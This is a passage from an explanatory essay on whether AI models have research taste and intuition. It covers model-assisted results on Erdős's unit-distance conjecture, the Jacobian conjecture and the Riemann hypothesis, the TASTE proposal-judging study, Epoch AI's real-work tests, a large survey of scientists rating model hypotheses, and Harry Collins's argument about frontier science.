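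The first concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each inner point has four such partners, which makes about 2*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, each inner point has 12, because a step of three squares across and four up also has length 1, and the total rises to about 6*n*. Finer grids do better, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

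An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). This means that for some fixed ε, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed the bound he conjectured. His intuition was that no such ε existed. A model that only repeated what mathematicians had written about the conjecture would have been unlikely to look for a counterexample.

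The second result also refuted a conjecture, this one about rules that use polynomials to turn each point into another. One such rule is (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another, (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks small regions, and for the first rule it is 1 everywhere. According to the Jacobian conjecture, whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial rule undoes the original. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

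In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials in three variables, of degree up to five, have 168 coefficients, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ combinations to try. Something must have narrowed the search, as a network's scores do for a chess program. We can't tell from Tao's remark whether that was an immediate sense of what looked promising or a long chain of reasoning.

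The third result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge said he had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), so at least part of the early judgement about where to look was human.

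Text, rewards, long reasoning and human guidance could all have contributed to these results. Text supplies definitions, known theorems and methods that worked on similar problems. But the models of 2023 were trained on much of the same mathematics and couldn't produce comparable results, so text alone doesn't explain them. Rewards for correct answers can teach a model which approaches tend to succeed, as search taught the chess networks. Long reasoning lets a model try an approach and abandon it, so a poor first idea does less harm. In chess, researchers can estimate some of these effects by comparing systems with and without search. They can't make such a comparison from the mathematical successes, which also don't show how often a model's promising ideas failed.

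### Choosing between research proposals

A proof checker can give a model feedback when an idea fails. Nobody can check a research proposal that way, and its author may wait years to find out whether the idea works. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, even experts should struggle to develop reliable intuitions about proposals.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by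 at least two points, for which the estimated human agreement was 77%.

The best model, Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred in 60% of pairs. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so it may have been little better than guessing. Its score rose to 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

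Newer models have not closed the gap. In a November rerun, two scored near chance and one below it, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% could easily be luck, but the rerun gives no sign that the models' judgement of proposals has improved along with their mathematics.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable wrote very little reasoning, so neither gave a considered opinion. The objection is fair for a test of research judgement, but these conditions make the results more relevant to intuition.

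*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested models on longer tasks from the group's own work. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

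These are one organisation's tasks and standards, and such work requires much more than quick judgement. But an expert often senses early on that a first attempt isn't good enough, or that one result in a table matters more than the rest, and the models seem to be weak at this. The weakness doesn't extend equally to all expert work, since two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

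### What scientists think of models' ideas

The largest study of research judgement is a survey by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and 6,749 took part. The scientists rated hypotheses that 26 models had generated from the problems in the scientists' own papers. The models received the background and the open question, but not the scientists' hypotheses.

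The scientists proposed that an expected effect would be absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suggest that journals publish few negative findings, and that much of what scientists know about failed approaches stays in laboratory notebooks and conversations. If so, this is an example of knowledge that text leaves out. But the scientists may also have had preliminary results that the models lacked.

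Models' ideas may also be less varied than people's. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas. Bao and colleagues found this narrowness only in models that answer without reasoning first. Models that reason first produced ideas as varied as those of the human authors.

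Bao and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to judge the hypotheses, and the models' ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Two of the models also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, which resembles the self-preference Epoch AI found.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. It learned to give each hypothesis a score *s* such that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

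1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

For example, a lead of 0.8 means a 69% chance that the scientist prefers A. On pairs it had not seen, the version trained on biology picked the hypothesis the scientist rated higher in 69% of cases for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability of being true. The best ready-made model for predicting human preferences did so in 49%, 53% and 55% of cases.

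The trained model also beat a human benchmark, the 61% rate at which reviewers for scientific conferences agreed on which of two submissions was better. The comparison is loose because those reviewers were judging whole papers, many of them in other fields. Agreement about ideas may be lower. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), two halves of a group of expert reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas were among the best or worst.

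The result suggests that a model can learn some scientific taste from records of researchers' choices, but doesn't pick it up reliably from ordinary scientific text. The models in *TASTE* had no comparable training, so their low scores may not reflect a lasting limit.

It is less certain that the scientists' taste was good. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and they gave more weight to a hypothesis's probability of being true than to its novelty. They also knew that a model had written the hypotheses. A model trained to predict their ratings would learn their preference for familiar ideas along with any real insight.

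### Whether science requires new language

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the important difference is between closed domains and the frontier of science. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he accepts that computers can beat people in closed domains, such as games with fixed rules, mathematical problems or the prediction of how proteins fold. At the frontier, he argues, people still have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result. A 1980s program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it worked from data that already fitted them, while Kepler had to separate the data from the noise.

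Collins argues that this requires membership of a community, because human intelligence is found in groups more than in brains. English, for example, belongs to all its speakers, and no one person controls how it develops. Scientists likewise learn their field's language by immersion, and extend it when they meet something they have no words for. Language models can imitate the members of such a group very well, but Collins argues that they do not take part in it.

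The mathematical results don't refute him, because he had already conceded mathematics. People had also posed the three problems, and the Jacobian counterexample consists of ordinary polynomials. A better test would be whether mathematicians adopt a concept that a model introduced. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and a 76,000-line version followed within days. In early December 2026, it was too soon to know whether either proof contained an idea that mathematicians would want to name.

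The survey gives him more support. If scientists learn what doesn't work mainly by talking to colleagues, a model that only reads their papers will miss it. Bao and colleagues draw a distinction like his between scientists' current taste, which their model could learn, and a field's practice of revising that taste, which is harder to copy. If biologists changed their minds about what makes a hypothesis interesting, the model would need new ratings from them.

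But Collins's argument applies best to a model that has finished learning from a fixed collection of text. Scientists can now give a model their unpublished results, tell it why they rejected its last idea and train it on their answers. This is a form of taking part, though it differs from a student's years in a laboratory, and Collins gives no clear reason why it could never be enough. When he asks whether anyone can build a machine that fully mimics human intelligence, he answers "Not yet", which is a weaker claim than the one in his title.
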